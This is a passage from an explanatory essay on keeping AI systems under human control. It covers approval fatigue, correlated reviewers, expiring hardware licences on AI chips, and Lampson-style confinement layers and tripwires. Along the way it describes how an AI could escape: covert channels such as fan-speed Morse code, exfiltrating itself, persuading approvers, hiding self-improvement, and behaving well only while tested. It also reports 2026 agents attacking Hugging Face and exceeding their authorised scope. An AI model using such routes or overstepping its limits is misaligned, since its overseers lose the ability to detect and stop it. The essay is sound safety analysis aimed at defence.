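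Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group let through about 60 per cent of the actions that went too far. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes. Of the 148 actions that went too far and were carried out, participants had approved 133 when asked. Advance rules can prevent this only if people are willing to choose "never", which also blocks the action when it would be useful.

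A company could instead ask its approver to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests for individual actions. Users evidently think harder about plans, but they may reject one because they prefer a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

Replacing tired approvers would help only a little. If Anthropic's figures applied to the medicine company, changing the approver after every 50 requests would keep the chance of catching a dangerous request closer to 17 per cent than to 5 per cent. Approvers would still miss about five in six dangerous requests, and the company would have to train many more people.

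It would also be unwise to let the system learn from her approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue rather than of what the user wants. Software that turned every tenth approval into a permanent permission would give the system more freedom just when she had stopped reading the requests.

### When supervision is real

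Even a fully attentive person may be unable to supervise a system. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that a supervisor must understand the system and its outputs well enough to detect a failure, and must be able to intervene before it does harm. A company that merely has someone approve decisions an automated process has already made provides a "veneer of human oversight". Manheim and Homewood therefore want developers to name the risk that the supervisor is supposed to prevent and explain how the supervisor would notice it in time.

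The medicine company could probably make this case for a familiar solvent, because the approver knows its dangers and can stop the order. It would be much harder to make for a new molecule that harms patients only in combination with a common painkiller, through a mechanism nobody has studied. If the approver doesn't know the mechanism exists, reading the proposal twice won't reveal it. Manheim and Homewood make the same distinction for people who review past events, where a further review can correct a careless mistake but can't give reviewers knowledge they lack.

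A human overseer's understanding can also fade. Manheim and Homewood list loss of skill, boredom and alert fatigue among the ways human control fails. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, but if software handles everything else, they will have less practice for these decisions.

Schulman's idea of quizzing the approver is meant to ensure that she understands, and it would at least prove that she had read the explanation. But in the persuasion experiments, people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An approver could therefore answer every question correctly about an explanation that was false. To avoid this, the company would need another chemist to study each proposal independently and write the questions, which could take longer than the approval.

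### Whether more reviewers help

If one person is unreliable, a company might require several to agree. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general principle defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. How much this helps depends on whether the layers are independent.

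Suppose each reviewer at the medicine company wrongly approves 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and a request goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. If their mistakes are independent, three reviewers will all approve 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of dangerous requests.

Now suppose they all rely on the same report from the system, and in 5 per cent of dangerous cases the report is misleading in a way none of them can detect. All of them approve those requests. In the other 95 per cent of cases, each reviewer independently makes a mistake with probability 0.0526, so each still misses 10 per cent overall. The chance that all three are wrong is now

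0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501,

which is about fifty times higher than before.

| Reviewers who must all approve | Dangerous requests approved if mistakes are independent | Dangerous requests approved if they share a misleading report | Safe requests refused if each reviewer independently refuses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |

The third reviewer adds almost nothing when the report is misleading, but costs a salary and causes more refusals of useful medicines. Giving the reviewers different information would be better. One could read the system's report, another could see only the exact action it proposes, and a third could test the molecule in a separate laboratory. This would cost more than having all three read the same document, but the reviewers would be less likely to make the same mistake.

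Anthropic's experiment gives a real example of two reviewers whose mistakes overlap. Its software missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of those 116, about 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent of all the dangerous commands. Requiring both to approve would have reduced the number that got through from 116 to 110. This suggests that the commands the software missed were also harder for people to recognise, though the numbers are small.

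Adding reviewers can increase the danger if any one of them can release the system alone. If five reviewers each have a 2 per cent chance of giving in to the system, and their decisions are independent, the chance of release is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent, when one reviewer is enough. When all five must agree, the chance is about three in a billion. This second figure would be meaningless if a single argument worked on all five, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

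### Attachment to the system

People can also become reluctant to switch off a system they like. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite another campaign by users.

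The first campaign achieved what a system trying to stay in operation would have wanted, and it didn't depend on any plan by the model. But the protests don't show how common attachment to a model is, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to campaign. The protesters also broke no rules and risked nothing, so their behaviour is weak evidence that an employee would disobey an order to shut a system down.

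OpenAI could complete the second withdrawal because the users most attached to the model didn't make the decision. A gatekeeper who works with a system every day may be attached to it and also be the one who has to stop it. After a year with the medicine system, the approver might think of it as a colleague, and its successes would partly be hers. Shutting it down might also end her project and her job, giving her a reason to hesitate even if she felt no affection for it.

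Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations between strangers, and note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. Their results may therefore understate how much a system would influence someone who had worked with it for months. The results also do not show whether repeated conversations would sustain an effect that otherwise fades.

Rotating the approvers would limit how attached each one becomes to the system, but a new approver knows less about the system and has to rely more on what it tells her. Rotation also gives the system more people to try. If one person in fifty would give in to it, the chance that a single approver would is 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one of twelve approvers in a year would is about 22 per cent. The company could reduce this risk by requiring the outgoing and incoming approvers to agree on anything irreversible.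 It could also let someone who has never worked with the system decide whether to shut it down, as long as that person has another way to find out what it has been doing.

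## Permission to run that expires unless a human renews it

If the approver at the medicine company likes the system too much to switch it off, it keeps running, but it would stop by itself if its permission to run expired. The company's chips would carry out a fixed number of operations and then halt until a person authorised more. The lock would be part of the hardware, so it would not depend on the system's cooperation.

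Engineers call this arrangement offline licensing. A circuit enforces the dependence by stopping chips that could otherwise keep calculating. Its designers mostly want to keep people from using stolen or smuggled AI chips, or from training forbidden models. But the same circuit would also stop an AI that had escaped its operators' control, as long as the AI was still running on those chips.

### How a licence runs out

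*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts that any such scheme needs: a meter that counts what the chip does, a licence that states how much it may do, and a throttle that stops or slows the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, transfers to memory, clock cycles or energy.

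Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works out the cycle in detail:

1. When someone switches the chip on, its allowance is zero. A security circuit generates a long random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has the power to authorise its use.
2. If the authoriser agrees, she signs a licence for that number with a secret cryptographic key and sends it back.
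3. The circuit checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to the allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks a function that the chip can't work without, until a new licence arrives.

The signature relies on a pair of keys. The authoriser keeps the private key, which produces signatures. The chip contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not produce them, so someone who takes the chip apart and reads that key still can't forge a licence. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old licence, because each licence is valid only for the request it answers.

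Suppose one of the medicine company's chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a licence for 86,400 × 10¹⁵ = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations lasts one day at full speed and two days at half speed. A licence with a one-day time limit instead would expire after a day however little work the chip had done.

### Stopping by default

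An ordinary off-switch works only if someone notices the danger, decides to act and reaches the switch in time, and the signal gets through. Petrie points out that an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. He therefore uses a dead man's switch, which takes effect when a person does nothing, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

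Tao (2025) argues in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* that, because an AI is software on chips that need electricity, people can keep control if they manage the power switches physically and never fully digitise that control. This would protect the switches from hacking, and it needs no new kind of chip. But a person still has to turn the power off, and Tao warns that the number of people using AI and its growing ability to persuade them make complete control very hard.

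The default also changes what a system gains from influencing the approver. If a reassuring report leaves her undecided for a week, a system with an off-switch runs for another week, while one on a daily licence stops within a day. The licensed system needs her consent every day, so it has more reason to influence her, but it has to succeed each time. Because the licence depends on an actual decision, it can also stop a system while everyone is still alive, unlike the computing service that would destroy itself only if humanity died out.

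Harmless failures to renew permission also stop useful work. A broken cable or a sick approver could stop a hospital from issuing prescriptions. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore a lost connection or deliver a renewal by satellite or on a storage device, but longer licences also let a dangerous system run for longer.

### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre wants governments to use licences of this kind to keep anyone from building superintelligence. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he calls the party that grants permission the "governor". By default the governor would be the company that sells the chips, but several governors could share the role. A chip might then accept a licence only if three out of five had signed it. If each licence covers a small amount of work, the owner needs new permission almost continuously, and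 a governor can turn a model off by withholding permission.

An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* gives an example in which any cluster of closely connected chips able to perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote governor. Each request would come with measurements of the cluster's activity. The law would also forbid anyone to put more than 10²⁷ operations into a model or to run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

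A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the limit of 10²⁷ operations. With daily licences, a governor could end the training on any of those days, rather than relying on a single limit that a company might cross unnoticed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives a similar argument for licences, which governments could use to pause AI development after the chips have left the factory, unlike a ban on exports.

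Aguirre thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, so a licence has to work earlier, while people can still stop the systems they have. He also accepts that limits on computation will become outdated. As chips get faster, the rules will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and as algorithms improve, a model will need fewer operations to reach the same ability. He cites a study which found that image recognition needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁷ operations would need only about 10²⁵ five years later.

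### What engineers have built

Related locks are already in use. Owners can remotely lock some stolen phones, and customers of Intel's On Demand programme buy licences to unlock functions of processors they already have. Cloud companies can suspend a customer's account. If the medicine company rented its computers, it could ask the provider to end its access every evening unless a named person renewed it. The provider's software would enforce the expiry, without special chips.

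A lock built into AI chips is much further away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware, and rates on-chip meters and hardware off-switches as plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari quotes an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use four years after that. If the firms had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared, enough chips would be in use sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034.

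Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), may be quicker to introduce. It puts the licence check in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, and estimates that existing chips with certain common security features could support this within a year. The H100 seems to have those features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers firmware licences for current chips, and notes that someone could deliver each renewal on a physical drive. This would suit the medicine company, whose closed room has no internet connection.

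### What the designers say about tampering

Petrie now considers firmware a stopgap, because a sophisticated attacker with physical access could focus on a single weak point. His later design spreads thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Every block checks its own licences and controls some simple but essential function, such as routing data. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

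An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks in Petrie's design without breaking the circuits beside them, whereas attackers usually need to find only one weakness. The tools engineers commonly use to edit chips are also too coarse for the smallest modern features. Petrie recommends building several kinds of block into each chip, including some that use no cryptography, in case someone finds a flaw in one kind.

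His main aim is to prevent a secret private project with about a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a government that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal, partly because a government might have influenced their design or manufacture. He suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips and imaging their circuits to check for hidden changes made at the factory.

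Another design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts the controls in a single extra processor inside a sealed enclosure. If sensors detect an intrusion, the processor can erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers are confident some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues say such enclosures may keep staff from repairing faulty chips. In a cluster of thousands of chips, even rare false alarms could interrupt training.

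Ansari argues that no chip can be completely tamper-proof, so governments should aim for chips that reliably show signs of tampering. International nuclear inspections work in a similar way. This seems sensible for an agreement between countries, which can respond when they find tampering. It helps less with an AI that could use an unlocked chip to copy itself elsewhere before an inspector arrived.

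The designs mostly address attacks by people with laboratories. An AI confined to software can't cut open a chip, but it could look for flaws in the firmware, break into the computer that holds the private key, or persuade someone to renew the licence. Thousands of blocks in the silicon would do little to prevent the last two.

### Chips and copies outside the scheme

A licence controls a chip, but an AI model is a file that can run on other chips. If the medicine system copied itself to a computer without a lock, refusing to renew the licence would stop only the original. Petrie suggests that later versions might restrict a chip to approved models, but this would not affect chips without the lock.

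Many such chips already exist. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are making them in growing numbers, so each year of delay leaves more computing power outside any future scheme. They therefore think methods that work on existing chips are especially valuable, even though those methods are easier to defeat.

A model also needs far less hardware to run than to train, so a copy could run on a cluster well below Aguirre's threshold of about 1,000 H100s. Even training is becoming easier to spread out. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small compared with the most advanced ones, but they show that an AI can be trained without a large data centre.

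### Who holds the keys

Anyone who steals the private key can issue unlimited licences. If an attacker destroys every copy, all the chips that depend on the key stop permanently. Petrie recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must sign together.

The number of signatures required determines which failure is more likely. If all five of Aguirre's governors had to sign, a thief would need five keys, but a single government could shut down everyone's chips by refusing or failing to answer. If three signatures were enough, the chips could keep running with two governments absent, but a thief would need only three keys. Ansari lists what to do about an unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems of shared control.

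Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because few countries would accept chips that a foreign government could turn off. A country that feared this might build its own chips without the lock, adding to the computing power outside the scheme.

### When renewal becomes automatic

Petrie's security calculation assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day. No human could sign them individually, so software would have to do it under a general instruction from a person.

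If the software keeps signing until someone tells it to stop, the system again runs by default and a human must act to stop it, which defeats the purpose of a licence that expires. To avoid this, the software's own authority to sign would have to expire, for example every evening, unless the approver renewed it. She would then make one decision a day covering all the chips. But after a year of safe days, she may renew it out of habit, without checking whether she should.

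*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests tying renewal to conditions, such as a report on the chips' activity or location. This would at least give the approver something to check. But if the company automated the checking too, the system could keep running without anyone judging whether it should.

### Harm between renewals

A licence does not prevent harm that occurs before it expires. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large each licence should be, since smaller ones give more control but require more frequent renewals. The following table shows this trade-off for a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The last column assumes a system that works 50 times faster than a person.

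| Length of licence | Operations allowed | Renewals a year | Equivalent time at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 8,760 | 50 hours |
| 1 day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ | 365 | 50 days |
| 1 week | 6.05 × 10²⁰ | 52 | 350 days |
| 30 days | 2.59 × 10²¹ | 12 | About 4 years |

A short licence helps only if the person renewing it learns of the danger before the next renewal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but the company did not discover until 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Someone who renewed the agents' licence every morning, relying on what the company knew, would have had no reason to refuse during the attack.

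### Whether people would let a licence lapse

An approver who knows of a danger may still renew the licence because too many people need the system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method of hazard analysis from safety-critical industries to AI. In one scenario, people recognise that they should take an AI offline but are unwilling to. A company may depend on the system for revenue, and a hospital may be unable to operate without it. Powerful investors may resist a shutdown, or managers may have staked their reputations on the project and find it hard to admit a problem.

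Suppose stopping the medicine system for a day costs £1 million, and letting it run would cost £50 million if it turned out to be dangerous. Refusing the licence is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 2 per cent. If hospitals come to rely on the system and a day's stop costs £10 million, refusing is worthwhile only once the chance exceeds 20 per cent. A rational approver could therefore accept ten times as much risk. In *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, Aguirre warns that AI systems could one day be as hard to turn off as social media or the internet.

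An expiring licence doesn't lessen this problem. The approver can stop the AI by doing nothing, but if patients go without medicine because she didn't sign, people will blame her much as if she had switched it off. A partial refusal would be easier. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a US research institute, in which chips without a licence fall to 1 per cent of their normal performance. A governor could also renew licences for enough chips to keep up the hospitals' daily work while stopping research on new molecules, provided the hospital work was not the dangerous part.

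Barrett and colleagues identify possible causes of failure but don't measure how common they are. Events in 2026 provide some evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company also delayed its largest planned run of such training until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

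In September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with software tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), reported that training would resume only once the company was confident it had additional safeguards. The pause works like an expired licence, because training stays stopped until someone decides it is safe. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

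These pauses are evidence that competing companies will sometimes stop valuable work. Both companies did, OpenAI more than once. But if the press was right to read the September statement as a pause in training, they stopped only training, tests and models that customers didn't yet have. No hospital had to send patients away because of a pause. When customers protested at losing GPT-4o, which they were already using, OpenAI at first gave in.

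We can therefore learn little from the pauses about what people would do if essential services depended on the AI. A regulator could find out how serious the problem is before an emergency by letting licences lapse on announced days. If a hospital could not get through a planned day without the medicine system, its managers would know they needed a replacement before they could safely refuse a renewal.

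## Closing the physical and digital paths out

An expiring licence stops only the chips it covers, so a copy of the system could keep running on somebody else's computer. The medicine company therefore also has to keep the system from getting out of its room or sending out anything the company hasn't checked.

### Lampson's three kinds of channel

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program. Suppose the program calculates her taxes. It needs her income, and it might send this to its owner. If it gets her taxes wrong, she can use the wrong answer as evidence to claim her money back, but she will probably never find out if it leaks her income.

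Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- A storage channel is a place where the program can write something that an outsider can read later. Two flatmates who never meet can leave each other notes in a kitchen drawer.
- A legitimate channel exists to carry information, but the program uses it to carry more than it should. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner has to see. A plumber could agree with his office that any invoice ending in 7 pence means the customer has a dog.
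- A covert channel doesn't exist to carry information at all. Neighbours can tell from the lights in a house whether anyone is at home. In a computer, one program can slow down the others by working harder, and another program can read a message from the changes in speed.

The medicine company has all three. The system could write to a disk that a chemist later takes home, hide a message in the molecules on its screen, or vary its electricity use. IAI's *The AI containment problem* gives another example, an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

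The simplest rule would forbid a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this impractical because even opening a file requires help from the operating system. He proposed instead that any program it calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts that program. The customer would also decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, she could calculate the bill from a published price list, so that the program could only accept or refuse the job. The operating system could hide the program's workload by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk activity.

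Hiding activity in this way wastes computing power, so Lampson suggested accepting some leakage but limiting its speed. At one bit per second, a channel carries 86,400 bits a day, or roughly 1,800 words of plain English. Sending out an AI model stored in a one-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits) would take about 250,000 years at that speed. A slow leak could therefore let an AI send instructions to someone outside, but not a copy of itself.

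Designers have to know that a channel exists before they can block or slow it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he based his three kinds of channel on the six examples he could think of. Whether anyone could prove that a box has no other way out is a separate mathematical question.

### How much confinement researchers will accept

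Lampson's customer only wants to keep a secret, but people who test an AI also need to protect the tests. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) points out that air-gapping, or physically disconnecting a computer from outside networks, does not do this. Even without an internet connection, a system could falsify its results, interfere with the monitoring software or leave a dormant copy of itself in the hardware.

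They describe three grades of containment, which differ in how much inconvenience they cause:

- Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running software. It suits researchers who don't expect to build a human-level system but want to be safe if they do so by accident.
- Medium containment adds modest costs. Researchers might prevent the system from gathering information about them between runs, or add an outside supervisor and test it with regular drills.
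- Heavy containment should hold even a superintelligence. Examples are a data centre in a very inaccessible place, and a form of encryption that lets the system calculate with data it can't read.

Babcock and colleagues expected competing researchers to reject heavy containment, because anyone who used it would fall behind. They thought responsible researchers would probably accept measures that raised costs less than about tenfold. They also worried that when a box is usable only up to a point, a researcher who reaches that point may disable something essential to get on with her work.

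### What each layer stops and what it costs

Computer scientists propose using several barriers because any one of them may fail. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and arranges them in levels, like the safety systems of a nuclear power plant. The first level is a design that fails safely. The second is limiting the AI's abilities and monitoring it for signs that it has turned against its owners. The third is isolating it, and the fourth is meant to stop it if it escapes.

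Isolation prevents the system from acting directly on the outside world. Turchin considers sites as remote as the Moon, Mars and Pluto, but most researchers would rely on software. Babcock and colleagues found that critical flaws had been discovered in every major sandboxing product within the previous two years. AI work makes isolation harder still because it needs many connected machines. It also needs graphics chips, whose control software is complicated and has deep access to the computer. The usual sandboxes were not designed for either. A system cut off from the internet also can't look anything up or order supplies.

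Limits on input keep the system from getting information that would help it escape, such as personal details about the staff, books on psychology or negotiation, and the manuals for its own hardware. Security engineers usually distrust defences that depend on secrecy, but Babcock and colleagues think secrecy works better here because the researchers control everything the system learns from. These limits interfere with some tasks more than others. A system that is supposed to learn what people value, for example, needs a lot of information about them, which would also help it manipulate them.

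Limits on output make it harder to send hidden messages or smuggle out the system itself. The company could restrict the system to short answers, or hold back each answer for a day while somebody checks it. Turchin suggests making the model so large that it can't leave quickly. At a billion bits a second, a file of 175 gigabytes would take 23 minutes to send, while one of a million gigabytes would take three months. However, large models are expensive to run, and the system might manage to compress itself. Turchin expects that the compression would take time and might be visible from outside.

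Stunting weakens the system itself rather than its connections. Developers can restrict its memory and computing power, or withhold the knowledge it would need to improve itself. Turchin also suggests adding random errors to its internal workings. If each step of a plan then has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, a plan of 500 steps succeeds only 0.7 per cent of the time, and a system that takes those odds into account may not try to escape. The errors would do less damage to a search for molecules, because chemists can test the suggestions and discard the bad ones. But the errors would also spoil any useful work that takes 500 steps, and a system that can check and repeat its own steps would recover from many of them.

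Tripwires shut the system down when they detect suspicious activity. Babcock and colleagues distinguish technical tripwires, which might detect that the system has changed its own code, from semantic ones, which check its reasoning for a dangerous plan. Turchin puts a lot of hope in semantic tripwires, because a system can't hide its thoughts before it has thought of hiding them. The first thought of hiding might be visible, though perhaps only for a millisecond, and only if people or software can read the system's reasoning. Turchin acknowledges that most neural networks are opaque.

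False alarms are the main drawback of a tripwire. If a tripwire checks the medicine system every minute and wrongly reacts to one check in 10,000, it will stop the work about once a week. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give too many false alarms.

If the AI escapes its box, the last measures include antivirus software that recognises it, cutting off the online services it depends on, and shutting down parts of the internet. Turchin even considers starting a second AI solely to stop the first, which risks a war between them. He contrasts an escaped AI, which gains resources as it spreads, with radioactive contamination, which gets weaker. These measures would also harm everyone else who uses the same networks, so officials might hesitate until it was too late.

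### Multiplying the layers

If the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failing, as it was for reviewers who must all approve a request. Five layers that each hold 90 per cent of the time would all fail with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

A stolen administrator's password could defeat every layer at once, much as a misleading report could fool every reviewer. If the chance of such a theft is 1 per cent, the total chance of failure becomes

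0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01001,

or about 1 per cent, which is a thousand times higher. Adding a sixth layer would make almost no difference, while halving the chance of a stolen password would nearly halve the danger.

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail if each fails 10% of the time | With a 1% shared cause as well | If each fails 90% of the time against a stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|
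| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 35% |

Turchin makes a similar calculation with much weaker layers. Thirty independent layers that each fail 90 per cent of the time would all fail only about 4 per cent of the time. But Turchin also reports Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying many small probabilities in this way. An agent capable enough to get through one layer may be capable enough to get through all of them, or may find a route that avoids them. The failures would then not be independent, because the agent's intelligence would be their shared cause.

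The nuclear comparison supports both sides of this argument. Turchin observes that layered defences have always prevented a full-scale nuclear explosion at a power plant. At Chernobyl, though, several layers were missing or out of action at once. The reactor had no concrete containment building, the emergency generators were off, and the control rods briefly made the reaction stronger. These weaknesses were not independent, because the same industry had designed the whole plant and the same staff were running it.

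The calculation also covers only one attempt. If a company runs 1,200 agents and each makes 100 attempts, a box that fails once in 100,000 attempts has about a 70 per cent chance of failing at least once. A system that had to start again after every failure would need 100,000 attempts on average to get through all five layers. If it could keep its progress, it would need about 50, because a layer that fails 10 per cent of the time takes ten attempts on average.

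Tripwires are therefore more useful in a layered box than their own detection rate suggests. If an alarm stops the system and wipes whatever it has gained, the second figure applies instead of the first. Babcock and colleagues recommend placing tripwires in the outer layers, where the system has more trouble finding them. They also recommend combining different types of barrier, because two products of the same type tend to have similar weaknesses.

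### Whether a perfect box would be any use

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers considers how to make confinement perfect. People would create the AI inside a virtual world, where it could act freely without affecting anything outside. They would watch how it behaved and give it access to the real world only if it turned out to be benign.

Chalmers concludes that a completely leakproof world of this kind would be impossible, or at least pointless. The AI is useful or interesting only if it has some effect on people, who must at least observe it. When they observe it, information passes from its world into theirs and can influence them, and they decide whether to release the AI. They could prevent this only by never observing the AI, but then they would learn nothing from building it.

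Confinement also has to keep information from reaching the AI. An AI that has read human books could work out how people think, and might behave in whatever way would persuade an observer to let it out. Even without books, it might learn something about its designers from how they built its world.

Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds for early systems. He thinks a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed, but that people could observe weaker systems for a while without giving them control over anything real, and could slow the simulation down while deciding what to do. His argument rules out perfect safety, but an imperfect box can still reduce the danger, as a laboratory's airlock does even though scientists pass through it. At the medicine company, a screen that shows only molecules gives the chemists what they need and reveals far less than a free conversation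 would.

### The case that boxing is easier than it looks

Chalmers's worry about information getting in may have a partial solution. In *Side-channels*, the researcher who writes as davidad argues that designers can prevent a specialised AI from learning particular facts, such as facts about human psychology or viruses, if they meet two conditions.

The first requirement is that the training data must be just as likely to occur in a universe where octopus-like creatures made of silicon compounds had built the AI and atoms worked differently. For example, a program that learns Go by playing against itself is given only the board and the rules, which contain nothing about human beings. According to davidad, this may be why people have a strong intuition that even an arbitrarily skilled Go program would not kill them.

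The second condition is that the computation is deterministic, so the same data always produces the same result. The program would have no access to a clock, a network or random numbers, and it would run on error-correcting memory. Nothing that happened outside could then change what it learned.

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* goes further, arguing that the rare hardware faults that still occurred would be random, and that nobody can learn anything from random data. The post puts the chance that such a system would learn about viruses at zero, unless its developers had given it data on them. It also claims that the method need not slow the system down, which would remove one of the main reasons for avoiding containment.

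The argument is convincing for a program like the Go player, but it covers only part of the problem. In the comments on *side channels input versus output*, davidad accepts that processors leak information outwards and that determinism doesn't prevent it. A commenter replies that some known processor flaws also let information in. The first condition would also rule out the medicine system, which can't design drugs for people without knowing about the human body. Language models are even further from meeting it, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote.

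Developers may also decide not to use a box that works. *Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) explains that its author once thought such techniques feasible but changed his mind for nontechnical reasons. Microsoft had just released a public search engine with a powerful OpenAI model that had direct access to the internet, and free software let anybody connect a language model to online tools. By 2023, companies were skipping even easy isolation because customers wanted systems that could use the internet.

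### How capable a system a box could hold

Turchin thinks that many independent measures could give a fairly high chance of containing a human-level AI, but not a superintelligence. The box would therefore have to prevent a human-level AI from becoming superintelligent. To do so, the AI would have to improve itself while hiding this from its keepers, and these aims conflict. For instance, if it built a model of itself to experiment on, it would more than double its use of computing power, which a technical tripwire could detect.

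Turchin guesses that a system about as capable as ten people working together would be useful and still safe to confine, and that one as capable as 1,000 people could break most of the defences. These numbers are intuitions, as Turchin admits about the first, and an AI's abilities may not correspond to a number of people. A system could be worse than one person at chemistry and better than 1,000 at finding flaws in software, and the second ability matters more to whether a sandbox can contain it.

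Turchin thinks even a good box should be used sparingly. If each question carries a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, people can ask 1,000 questions with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. The answers might be enough to solve a few very hard scientific problems. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day, each as risky as one question, would run the same total risk on its first day.

Others who work on confinement also see it as a way to gain time. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. He later described capability control as "at best temporary safety measures" in *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020). Babcock and colleagues want containment mainly for testing, so that researchers can develop systems that don't need to be contained.

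Chalmers reads Yampolskiy as saying that people should never release a confined AI, even if they have reason to think it benign. He is not sure he agrees, because somebody will probably build an unconfined system sooner or later, and it would be better if the first one were benign. Releasing a benign system first depends on being able to tell, while it is still confined, whether it would behave well outside, but a system that suspected it was being tested could behave well until its release.

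Turchin adds that a box can make matters worse. It might cost billions of dollars that could have gone to other safety research, and owners who feel protected by it may run more dangerous experiments. It also gives an advantage to projects that don't use one.

### Containment failures in 2026

By 2026, developers were testing agents that could break into computer systems, and some of these agents reached real targets. The lesson about confinement in each case depends on whether the developers had properly closed off the agent's ways out.

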